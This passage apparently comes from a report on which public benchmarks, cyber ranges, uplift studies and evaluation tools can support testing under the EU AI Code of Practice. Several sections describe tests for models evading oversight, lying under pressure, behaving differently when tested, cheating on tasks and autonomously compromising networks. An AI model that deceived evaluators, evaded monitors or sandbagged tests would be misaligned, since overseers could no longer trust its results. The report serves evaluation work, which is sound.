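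Researchers can also measure how much a model speeds up people's work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it measured only how much the newer model added over the older one. This design would suit a provider comparing a new model with its predecessor.

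The best evidence about AI research may be inside AI companies. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

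Two public sets of tests deal with deception. Google DeepMind released sixteen tests in 2025. Five concern a model's ability to get round oversight, and eleven concern its ability to reason about itself and its situation. The tests measure capability, so a low score is fairly reassuring. A model that cannot get round a simple monitor when asked to is unlikely to do so on its own initiative. Google DeepMind found no worrying level of either ability in the models of the time, but that finding does not apply to the models of late 2026.

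MASK, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in the same year, measures a model's propensity to lie. Evaluators first ask neutral questions to establish what the model believes. They then pressure it to say something else, for instance by making it a company's spokesperson, and check whether its statement contradicts its belief. Most of the examples are public. Frequent lying is a clear warning, but honest answers are weaker evidence, because a model may recognise the test or behave differently when more is at stake.

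### Cyber offence: benchmarks and simulated networks

The two best-known public benchmarks for cyber offence resemble the invented test with two virtual computers but are larger. Cybench, from researchers at Stanford University, has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in which the model must find a hidden string. The human baseline is the time the fastest team took, which ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours. CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, is closer to real work. It uses 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. The model gets a description of the flaw and the vulnerable code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Software checks that the input triggers it in the old version but not in the repaired one. CyberGym has no timed human baseline.

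Cybench and CyberGym are both freely available, but Cybench is saturated. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench task it was given and about 83% of CyberGym. Later models have probably scored higher on CyberGym. A provider could still use either benchmark as an early warning for a smaller model.

The UK's AISI has applied the time-horizon method to a suite of narrow tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. AISI reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, with each attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since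 late 2024.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do. The test is therefore suitable for tracking progress but not for ruling out a danger, since real attackers can buy more tokens. The suite can still separate models on some tasks. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from dig.watch, gives average pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

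AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must chain many steps into a complete attack. The first range that a model completed, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

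Zero Energy, a harder range, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. There were 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost per solution was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring capability, but the results do not show what an ordinary user could get the models to do.

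The high score is fairly strong evidence that these models can compromise a reasonably secure network without human help, and AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". It does not show that they could do so unnoticed, because no security team was watching. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the test is weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than about moving around once inside. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately in the next version.

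GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. A provider would like to cite such a result, but AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time they tried. Five months is slightly longer than the doubling time AISI had estimated in February, so a new range may be out of date by the time it is ready. Providers also cannot use Zero Energy on their own, because AISI runs it. AISI has so far published results only for OpenAI's models, but it intends to test other companies' models.

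### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

The tests that most directly measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon are the least suitable for publication. A good question about overcoming a real obstacle, together with its answer, gives readers part of the instructions. Even without answers, the questions could show a malicious reader which steps are hard. Nuclear weapons add a legal problem because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. A company whose staff have no clearance could not write the most relevant questions or lawfully check the answers.

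Evaluators therefore use *proxy tests*, which measure safer knowledge or skills that a dangerous project would also require. WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark) is the most accessible. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published it in 2024 with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, after removing the most sensitive material. Anyone can download it and run it in an afternoon. But GPT-4 already answered about 82% of the biology questions correctly when the benchmark came out, which left little room for later models to score higher. Multiple-choice questions about background knowledge also don't test most of what makes laboratory work difficult.

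The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio led and published in 2025, gets closer to that. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next. An answer is marked correct only if it includes all the true statements and no false ones. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on the test. SecureBio restricts access to the questions.

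o3 scored 44%, which leaves room for the test to distinguish between later models. But the test offered much less reassurance once models outscored the experts, which happened well below a perfect score. After that, a provider could no longer argue that its model knew less about practical virology than someone an attacker might recruit.

For classified subjects, a government can keep the real tasks to itself. It can test the model and tell the provider only the overall finding, or write a proxy task for the provider to use. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic on nuclear risk since 2024. Such arrangements make testing more relevant but less transparent, because outside researchers and the AI Office may be unable to inspect the tasks.

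Proxy tests measure a model's knowledge, and randomised human uplift studies test whether that knowledge helps people. Because participants must not make anything dangerous, these studies also use proxies, usually harmless laboratory work that requires similar techniques.

The largest such trial in a laboratory found no statistically significant benefit from language models, contrary to what results on the question sets would suggest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and the internet, others with the internet only. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the group without, a difference well within chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically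 significant either.

This is some evidence that high scores on virology questions overstate how much a model helps a beginner, but only weak evidence that it doesn't help at all. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The participants were also novices, who may not have known what to ask, and a trained biologist might have got more from the same models. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out. A provider that wanted to use such a study for a new model would have to start early, test a preliminary version, and argue that the final one was not much better.

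### Harmful manipulation

Persuasion tests can use real people because the topics need not be dangerous. In a typical trial, participants rate their agreement with a political statement, discuss it with a model, and rate it again. A control group skips the conversation, and the difference between the groups is the model's effect. The largest public example, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Conversations changed opinions considerably more than a written message did. This difference matters for the Code because its definition of harmful manipulation specifically mentions exchanges over several turns.

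Such a trial has no maximum score, so it does not saturate as a question set does. It also has no obvious danger threshold. If a model moves the average participant by ten points on a hundred-point scale, someone still has to decide whether that effect would be a systemic risk across millions of users. A low result would be more useful if the participants resembled the people in the risk scenario. But those people may be targets who do not know that someone is trying to influence them, or a head of government making a decision in a crisis, and researchers could hardly run an ethical experiment on either.

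Simulated tests are cheaper. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money out of another model. The score depends on how often the con artist succeeds and how much it gets. In the Attempt to Persuade Eval, from the research group FAR.AI, a model talks to a simulated user about topics that include harmful ones, and another model judges whether it tried to persuade the user. Both tests are public, and neither has a human baseline. MakeMePay measures skill against a target that may be more or less gullible than a person. FAR.AI's test measures willingness to persuade, so a model that refuses every harmful request could do well and still be highly persuasive once someone removed its safeguards.

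### A selection table

For the full assessment before release, a provider of a leading model would probably need more than the public benchmarks in this table. It would want at least one harder or more realistic test for each risk, and would often have to build it or ask someone else to run it. Throughout, "low score" means a low score obtained with good elicitation.

| Risk | Test | Openness | Headroom in late 2026 | What a high score permits | What a low score permits |
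|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | WMDP | Public | Very little | The model has relevant background knowledge | Expert-level help is unlikely |
| | Virology Capabilities Test | Restricted | Uncertain; models passed the expert average in 2025 | The model can solve practical problems on paper, so test further | The model adds little to what an expert knows |
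| | Human uplift trial | Method public, details often restricted | No fixed ceiling | The model helps people like the participants with the proxy task | Little help for such people, if the trial was large enough |
| Loss of control | Time-horizon suite | Code and data public, some tasks private | Little in the January version; more in November's, with mostly estimated human times | The model can do long, well-specified software tasks alone | Long autonomous projects are unlikely to succeed |
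| | RE-Bench | Public | Probably little | The model can do some research engineering | Fully automated AI research is unlikely |
| | Google DeepMind's oversight and self-reasoning tests | Public | Uncertain; needs fresh results | The model might evade simple oversight | Evading similar oversight is unlikely |
| | MASK (score = rate of lying) | Mostly public | Not a test of ability | The model lies under pressure | Weak reassurance about other settings |
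| Cyber offence | Cybench | Public | None | The model has competition-level hacking skills | Sophisticated attacks without human help are unlikely |
| | CyberGym | Public | Little | The model can trigger known flaws in real software | Large-scale exploitation of flaws is less likely |
| | Zero Energy | Report public; AISI runs the test | None for the best models | The model can compromise a fairly secure network with no active defenders | Attacks on better-defended networks are unlikely on a similar budget |
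| Harmful manipulation | Persuasion trial with people | Method public; needs new participants | No fixed ceiling or agreed danger level | The model can shift opinions in conversation | Little effect on similar people and topics |
| | MakeMePay | Public | Uncertain | The model can manipulate a simulated target | Weak reassurance about real people |
| | Attempt to Persuade Eval | Public | Not a test of ability | The model is willing to attempt harmful persuasion | The model's refusals work in this setting; its skill is unknown |

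## How much of the required ground public benchmarks cover

There is at least one public test for each of the Code's four specified risks, but it is less clear how much of the Code's requirements these tests cover together. Some researchers have sorted existing benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists. Others have assembled benchmarks into suites meant to follow the Act or the Code.

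### What commonly reported benchmarks test

The Code lists model capabilities and propensities that can contribute to systemic risk, such as offensive cyber skills, autonomy and a tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact). In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many benchmark questions tested each of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from this list. They chose six benchmarks after reading the public reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which ones these companies used.

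| Benchmark | Content | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 |
| BBQ | Questions that reveal social stereotypes | 58,492 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied tasks that earlier models found difficult | 6,511 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions written by experts | 2,500 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 790 |

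None of the company reports mentioned Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers added it to see whether a newer benchmark would fit the Code better.

The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, too many to label by hand, so a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled them. To check the labels, five researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Gemini's agreement with the researchers was 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities, good for a task that involves this much judgement.

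On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions tested for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance. The paper describes these as shares of the "regulatory-relevant" questions, but its counts give the same figures when divided by all the questions in each benchmark. The hallucination share varied widely between benchmarks, at about 7% for BBQ and about 93% for TruthfulQA. A question can have several labels, so the category shares add up to more than 100%.

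Very few questions covered the dangerous capabilities. Gemini found 31 on offensive cyber skills, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 on autonomy. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or automated AI research.

Some of the larger counts overstate how much the benchmarks cover. Prandi and colleagues counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, and they acknowledge that MMLU therefore tests hallucination only incidentally. Most of the 9,502 questions counted as testing the handling of several types of media contain only text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram. The 813 questions on misalignment are mostly about ethical theories and come from philosophy exams.

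One result looks like a labelling error. Gemini labelled 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a model's tendency to use its capabilities harmfully, and the same number as testing hallucination. The researchers conclude that harmful use is a very high priority in the benchmark. But the benchmark consists of difficult academic questions and puzzles, and it is hard to see how three-quarters of them could test for harmful use.

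The researchers also grouped the categories under the Code's four risks. By their count, 88.2% of the questions were relevant to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to weapons, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control. The figure for manipulation is high because it includes every question on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

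### What the count does and does not establish

The choice of benchmarks largely determined these results. Four of the six test general knowledge or reasoning, and the other two test bias and truthfulness, so it is unsurprising that they contain little about weapons or hacking. MMLU alone supplied 115,700 questions, or 59% of the total. Its test set has only about 14,000, so most of the rest are probably the training questions distributed with it. Developers do not report scores on those.

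Adding a few of the dangerous-capability tests that already existed would have substantially increased coverage. The researchers' own survey of company reports lists SecureBio tests that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but the six benchmarks do not include them. WMDP alone would have added 3,668 questions, compared with the 48 that Gemini found on weapons and cyber offence. RE-Bench and Google DeepMind's oversight tests would have covered two of the three missing capabilities.

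Counting questions is also a poor way to measure coverage when the tests differ so much in size. RE-Bench consists of a few long research problems, so the share of questions on AI research would have rounded to zero even if the researchers had included RE-Bench.

The 597 validation questions came from the same six benchmarks, so they probably included few or none on evading oversight or self-replication. The validation could therefore hardly test whether Gemini would recognise such questions, though it could do so for questions about bias. The zeros are still plausible, because nobody designed these benchmarks to cover evading oversight or self-replication.

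Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at benchmarks that developers commonly disclosed, and that companies also commission specialised tests, often in confidence. Their results are good evidence that a provider who reported only benchmarks like these would have almost nothing to show the AI Office about weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control. But public tests for those risks may exist outside the benchmarks they studied, so the paper goes too far when it extends its findings to "the evaluation ecosystem".

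### The Joint Research Centre's two studies

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a survey that lists 144 tests written specifically for safety. This suggests that the main shortage is of tests that fit the Code, more than of safety tests in general. Many of the 144 are very narrow, and many contain questions written by a language model, which can be unreliable. Safety research has also traditionally focused more on offensive or biased content than on the misuse and security risks that the Code emphasises. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing fairly mature but describes tests for manipulation and loss of control as early-stage.

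The study's main proposal is about which models should count as having systemic risk, not how their providers should meet Article 55. Under this "dual-trigger" framework, classification would depend on both a model's general capabilities and its harmful tendencies, as measured by safety benchmarks. The aim is to catch models that are behind the leaders overall but unusually likely to cause a particular kind of harm.

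To limit the cost, Vanschoren suggests testing in two tiers. All general-purpose models would undergo inexpensive capability tests and short checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and those meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo more thorough tests for specific risks.

The tiers partly undermine the dual trigger, because a mediocre model with specialised knowledge of pathogens could fall below the capability threshold and pass the early checks, which do not cover weapons. Nobody would then test its knowledge of pathogens, even though safety benchmarks are supposed to catch such models. Vanschoren was an external expert working from the third draft of the Code, and the study does not represent the Commission's position.

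*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, reviews about 110 studies, published from 2014 to 2024, of what goes wrong with benchmarks. The centre's summary of the review, *AI benchmarking* (2025), lists nine kinds of problem. Many benchmarks do not measure what their creators claim, and some creators never clearly define what they want to measure. Companies use scores in marketing, which discourages them from looking for faults. Developers may compete for the highest score instead of trying to learn about their models, and the models soon become too capable for the tests.

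The researchers looked for publications that mainly discuss the limitations of benchmarks, so their review lists faults but cannot show how common each one is. It also leaves out methods that depend on people during the test, such as red teaming. Still, its point about unclear definitions is especially relevant when someone substitutes a benchmark for a legal requirement, because the law often leaves the key terms open to interpretation.

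### COMPL-AI: from the Act to an average

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, made the first attempt to turn the whole Act into a set of benchmarks. They worked at the university ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. The European Commission welcomed the suite at its launch, according to Tech Monitor's *LatticeFlow AI introduces EU compliance evaluation framework for generative AI*. It turns legal text into a score in four steps:

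1. *Start with principles.* The Act's preamble sets out six ethical principles for AI, including transparency, privacy, and technical robustness and safety.
2. *Derive technical requirements.* The researchers looked for articles related to each principle and restated them in technical terms. For example, they derived "robustness and predictability" from Article 15, which covers high-risk systems, and from the evaluation duty in Article 55.
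3. *Choose benchmarks.* One of the tests for robustness asks MMLU questions with spelling mistakes, in different dialects or in other words, and checks how much the model's performance changes.
4. *Average the scores.* The software converts every result to a number between 0 and 1. It averages these for each requirement, then for each principle, and finally for the model.

GPT-4 Turbo came top of the 12 models tested, with 0.84, and the two lowest scored 0.72.

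The benchmarks for "cyberattack resilience" test whether an attacker can trick the model into breaking its instructions. They do not cover the Code's cyber risk, because they do not test whether the model could attack anyone else. The researchers gave no score for corrigibility (how easily people can correct a system or reverse its effects) because they found no clear technical definition or benchmark for it. For the evaluation duty in Article 55, the suite summarises the results of its other tests, none of which measured whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyber-attack.

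The scores for two requirements depended heavily on the test and do little to show how the models compare. Every model got a perfect 1 for protecting personal data because the available benchmarks could not detect memorised data in any of them. All of them got 0 for traceability because none came with a built-in watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as AI-generated.

The researchers chose a simple average because the Act does not rank its requirements. But a model could score 0 on one requirement and still have a respectable average, while the Act does not let a provider make up for breaching one duty by performing well on another.

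The current version of *COMPL-AI*, the software from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, runs on Inspect and includes newer tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam and MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. The developers changed how some benchmarks work, so they warn against comparing scores from the old and new versions, even on the same benchmark. They still list support for the Code's safety chapter as a goal. Of the tests they name, only MASK has a clear link to the Code's four risks.

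### The Systemic Risk Index: the same request in different forms

A newer suite, the Systemic Risk Index, starts from the Code instead of the Act's general principles. The research group EuroSafeAI published it in September, and Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) describe it in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They used a public database of AI risks to help link each of the four specified risks to more concrete harms, then linked those harms to existing benchmarks. They ran the resulting 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks on 18 models.

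The software presents each item in three forms:

- *Original*: the item as its authors published it. The result does not count towards the grade, because the model may have seen the item in training.
- *Reworded*: the same request in different words, in a more formal or casual style, or as a question about how one would do it. In another variant, the software asks the model to reconsider its first answer.
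- *Agentic*: the request within a realistic work setting. For example, a bare request for propaganda becomes a message from a political consultant, with notes from a strategy meeting attached. A language model writes these scenarios.

Some items have fixed correct answers. For the others, two language models judge the response. In a check of fewer than a hundred responses, they agreed with human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with each other. The software averages the scores, where 100 is the safest, and converts the average into one of fifteen grades from F− to A+. Users can also choose a worst-case score, which counts only the model's lowest result on each item across the reworded and agentic forms.

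| Model | Original | Reworded | Agentic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 65.4 |
| GLM 5 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 61.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 30.8 |

Rewording the items changed no model's score by more than 3.5 points, so memorising the exact wording of the originals probably did not help the models much. The agentic scenarios changed scores far more. Eleven models did worse in them, by as much as 21 points, and seven did better, by up to 8. GLM 5 and Qwen 3.7 Flash were about one point apart on the original items but 21 points apart in the scenarios, a gap that a provider running only the published versions would have missed.

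Worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages, but some of this drop comes from how the scores are calculated. Suppose a model handles each of five versions of a request safely 90% of the time, and its failures are independent. Its average score is 90, but it handles all five safely only about 59% of the time (0.9^5), so its worst-case score is 31 points lower even though it is equally reliable on every version. The worst case is a sensible measure if an attacker can keep rephrasing a request, but a large drop does not by itself show that a model has a hidden weakness.

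The changes may also have altered what some items test. A human rater who did not know how the researchers had produced each version compared 96 pairs and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. This fell to 67% for harmful manipulation items, and to four pairs out of eight for simple paraphrases of those items. The samples are small, but the results are a reason to be especially cautious about the manipulation scores.

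### What the Index leaves out

The Index covers the four risks unevenly. The dashboard lists eleven tests for harmful manipulation but only one for loss of control, a set of forced-choice questions about the model's preferences regarding power, resources and survival. A model's answers are weak evidence of what it would do with real access to computers. Several of the manipulation tests measure political attitudes, such as how favourably a model rates democratic and autocratic leaders. This differs from the risk described in the Code, which is that someone could use the model to distort other people's beliefs or behaviour.

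For weapons and cyber offence, the graded tests mostly measure whether a model agrees to help, and none measures how useful its help would be. WMDP, the only benchmark of hazardous knowledge on the list, is included for information and does not affect the grade. A model can therefore do well by refusing, as it can on FAR.AI's persuasion test.

Emmerson and colleagues try to account for this with a slider that brings in the model's general capability. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's score out of 100 on a general intelligence index, and *w* is the weight that the user chooses, the result is:

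score(*w*) = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

A model with a safety score of 85 and a capability score of 60 keeps its score of 85, an A−, when *w* is 0. When *w* is 0.5, its score falls to the square root of 85 × 40, or about 58, a C+. The slider shows how much the grade depends on a judgement about capability. But general intelligence is a crude substitute for the specific skills that the Code covers, such as finding software flaws.

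### Why a grade is not a finding of compliance

Article 55 places duties on providers and sets no pass mark for models. A provider could comply with a poorly graded model if it had tested the model thoroughly and dealt with the weakness it found through monitoring or restricted access, and could breach the duty with a model graded A+ if it had never done the tests. Outsiders who run benchmarks on a finished model cannot tell whether the provider did this work.

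Grades also depend heavily on which tests go into them. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity*, an earlier index from the first quarter of 2026, graded models on human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and refusal of socially harmful requests. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 78 and GLM-5 scored 63, partly because GLM-5 got 0 on one of the four criteria. The order was reversed in the September index, where Llama 4 Maverick averaged 61 and GLM-5 averaged 83. EuroSafeAI described the earlier index as conforming with the EU AI Act, but the Act provides no way to tell which of the two rankings is right.

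Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software, and Emmerson and colleagues state that their dashboard does not certify models or providers as safe or compliant. Scores from both suites are still easily mistaken for legal findings. Guldimann and colleagues wrote that their findings were in line with an earlier conclusion that no current model fully complied with the Act. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) then presented that conclusion as a COMPL-AI result. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so no provider could have been in breach of them at the time. INSAIT later announced COMPL-AI results for DeepSeek's models under a headline about "EU AI regulatory flaws".

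A small survey of people who had tried the Systemic Risk Index suggests that clearer design only partly solves this problem. Of the 21 participants, 20 said they could tell whether a higher score was better or worse, but only 10 said they understood what the score does not represent.

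## Running a public test to the Code's standard

The third appendix of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets requirements for how signatories test their models, including scientific rigour, elicitation, the testing of safeguards, and the people and resources needed. Free software now automates most of the mechanical work of testing, but the provider still has to make many of the decisions that the appendix covers.

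### One task in Inspect

Inspect is the open-source evaluation software of the UK's AISI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* includes a hacking test in which a model must find a hidden string, the "flag", on a Linux machine. One task goes through the software as follows:

1. *Dataset.* Inspect reads a record with the instructions for the model, the correct flag and any files that the task needs.
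2. *Sandbox.* It starts an isolated environment and copies the files there. The model's commands run inside it, so they should not affect the evaluator's own computers.
3. *Solver.* This is the part that produces an answer. For a quiz it can be a single call to the model. Here it is an agent, a basic scaffold in which the model reasons about the task, uses a tool, reads the result and starts again. The tools are a command line and the programming language Python.
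4. *Limits.* The example stops after 30 messages and allows three submissions. The user can also cap tokens, time or cost.
5. *Scorer.* The software checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag.
6. *Log.* Inspect saves a record of the run.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* page says the log contains the settings, the model's name, token use, errors, and the input, output and score for every task. If a reviewer corrects a score, for instance because the model cheated, the log can keep the old score, the reviewer's name and the reason for the change.

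Each of these parts can be replaced. An evaluator can run the same test on another model by changing one name in a command, or replace the basic agent with a commercial coding agent such as Claude Code.

Inspect does not check whether the settings are sensible. Thirty messages may be enough for a beginner's puzzle but far too few for a task that takes an expert a day. When a language model grades free-text answers, Inspect by default uses the model under test as the grader. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) warns that models used as graders sometimes favour their own output, so a provider should normally choose a different grader and check its grades against human ones.

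Two other tools are widely used. The non-profit research group EleutherAI maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, which is mainly for question sets. Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) runs many models under the same conditions and reports several measures for each, such as accuracy and bias.

| Tool | What it fixes | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The structure of a test and the format of the log; ready-made versions of many benchmarks | The agent, tools, limits, number of attempts and grader |
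| LM Evaluation Harness | The wording of questions, how to extract answers, and the scoring for each built-in benchmark | The number of worked examples in the prompt, the generation settings and how to combine repeated attempts |
| HELM | The selection of tests, the prompts and the measures | The choice of models and, outside its standard set-up, any effort to get the best performance from each |

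HELM's fixed conditions make results easy to compare but fit poorly with the Code's requirement for strong elicitation. Inspect suits agent tasks best and is probably the most natural choice for the Code's cyber and loss-of-control risks. With any of the three tools, evaluators still have to judge whether a test is relevant to a risk and whether a score is high enough to worry about.

### People, time and a written plan

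Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires a team that combines technical skill with knowledge of the risk. It lists three indications of sufficient expertise: a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, three years' work in a directly relevant field, or having developed a recognised evaluation method. A good programmer who has never worked in a laboratory could run a biology benchmark but might not notice if many of the answers were impractical.

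The team must have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the model's written reasoning ("chain of thought"), the values its network computes as it runs, and the version with the fewest safety measures. The team also needs relevant information about the training data, the model's standing instructions and earlier test results. Outsiders who test the public version of a model through an ordinary account have almost none of this.

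The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. That has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging and running them, and analysing the results. It seems reasonable for an existing benchmark, but it is too short for building a demanding new one. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy network, so a provider that wants a similar test has to start long before the model is ready.

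Providers must budget enough computing for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering work to find software bugs and refusals that could make the model look less capable than it is. A provider that planned to run each test only once would probably fall short, because the first run often mainly reveals what is broken.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* sets out practices for designing, implementing, executing and documenting a test. They aim for the same three qualities as the Code, which are internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, drew on fields with more experience of experiments, including statistics, psychology, economics and biology. Some suggestions apply to all evaluations, and others are specific to benchmarks or human uplift studies. NAAIMES refers its readers to them for uplift studies.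 RAND published these preliminary suggestions in May 2025, two months before the final Code, so they are useful advice but not an interpretation of the Code's text.

It also helps to *preregister* a test, which means recording the methods and planned analysis before seeing any results. NAAIMES regards this as best practice, and recommends drafting and approving the report of the results before the team gets the model. Without preregistration, someone who has tried six prompts can report whichever result is most convenient, and a provider testing for dangerous capabilities may prefer the lowest score.

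*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a protocol for preregistering and reporting evaluations. Two of the researchers work at the AI Office, but this does not make the protocol official guidance. Evaluators can still change their plan, because version 1.0 includes a step for spotting unexpected patterns and adjusting the analysis before carrying it out. Readers can then see which decisions the evaluators made after looking at the data.

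### Elicitation: how hard to try

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Its examples include giving the model more computing time for each answer, raising limits on its use, improving its scaffold, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning it (training it further on selected data). The minimum effort depends on who might misuse the model and how people are likely to use it.

The Code does not quantify what misusers can do, because this depends on the risk scenario. A lone beginner may type requests into a chat window and give up after an evening, while a criminal group could build its own scaffold and pay for thousands of attempts. The part of the Code on protecting models from theft describes a non-state group of outside attackers with roughly the ability of ten experienced professionals, several months, and a budget of up to €1 million. The Code does not apply this description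 to model evaluations, but a provider could reasonably use it for a serious cyber scenario, in which case thirty messages with a basic agent would be far too little effort.

Anyone who can download a model's parameters can fine-tune it to remove its refusals or improve a particular skill. A provider that plans to publish the parameters therefore has a strong reason to try such fine-tuning itself first.

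To determine expected use, the provider must consider the products it plans to build and any it knows of that already use similar models. If it sells a coding agent with web access and a long memory, the test should give the model equivalent tools.

Elicitation is a process of trial and error, and this creates a risk of *overfitting*: the evaluator adjusts the prompt until it suits the particular tasks in the test, and the score then overstates how well the model would do on others. NAAIMES calls tuning on the same data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

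- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, to see how the model behaves
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for trying out prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the settings are final

Few public tests of dangerous capabilities are large enough to split this way. A test with 40 tasks would leave only 8 to 12 for the evaluation set. NAAIMES describes its percentages as rules of thumb and notes that the number of tasks in a set matters more than the set's share of the total. A provider with a small benchmark could instead tune its settings on a similar test and keep all the benchmark's tasks for the final score.

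If overfitting has inflated a reference model's score, a newer model could too easily qualify as "similarly safe or safer" and escape external evaluation, even though an inflated score otherwise errs on the side of caution.

Less obvious settings also affect the result. Many models let the evaluator adjust reasoning effort, and more effort usually improves performance. Answers can vary even when the evaluator turns random sampling off, partly because of how the company running the model groups requests. Companies that host the same model may limit how much text it can take in, or store its parameters less precisely to save money. NAAIMES therefore recommends a small trial run to check that results roughly match published ones. A large gap may mean the evaluator is testing a degraded copy.

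### How much a score on 40 tasks establishes

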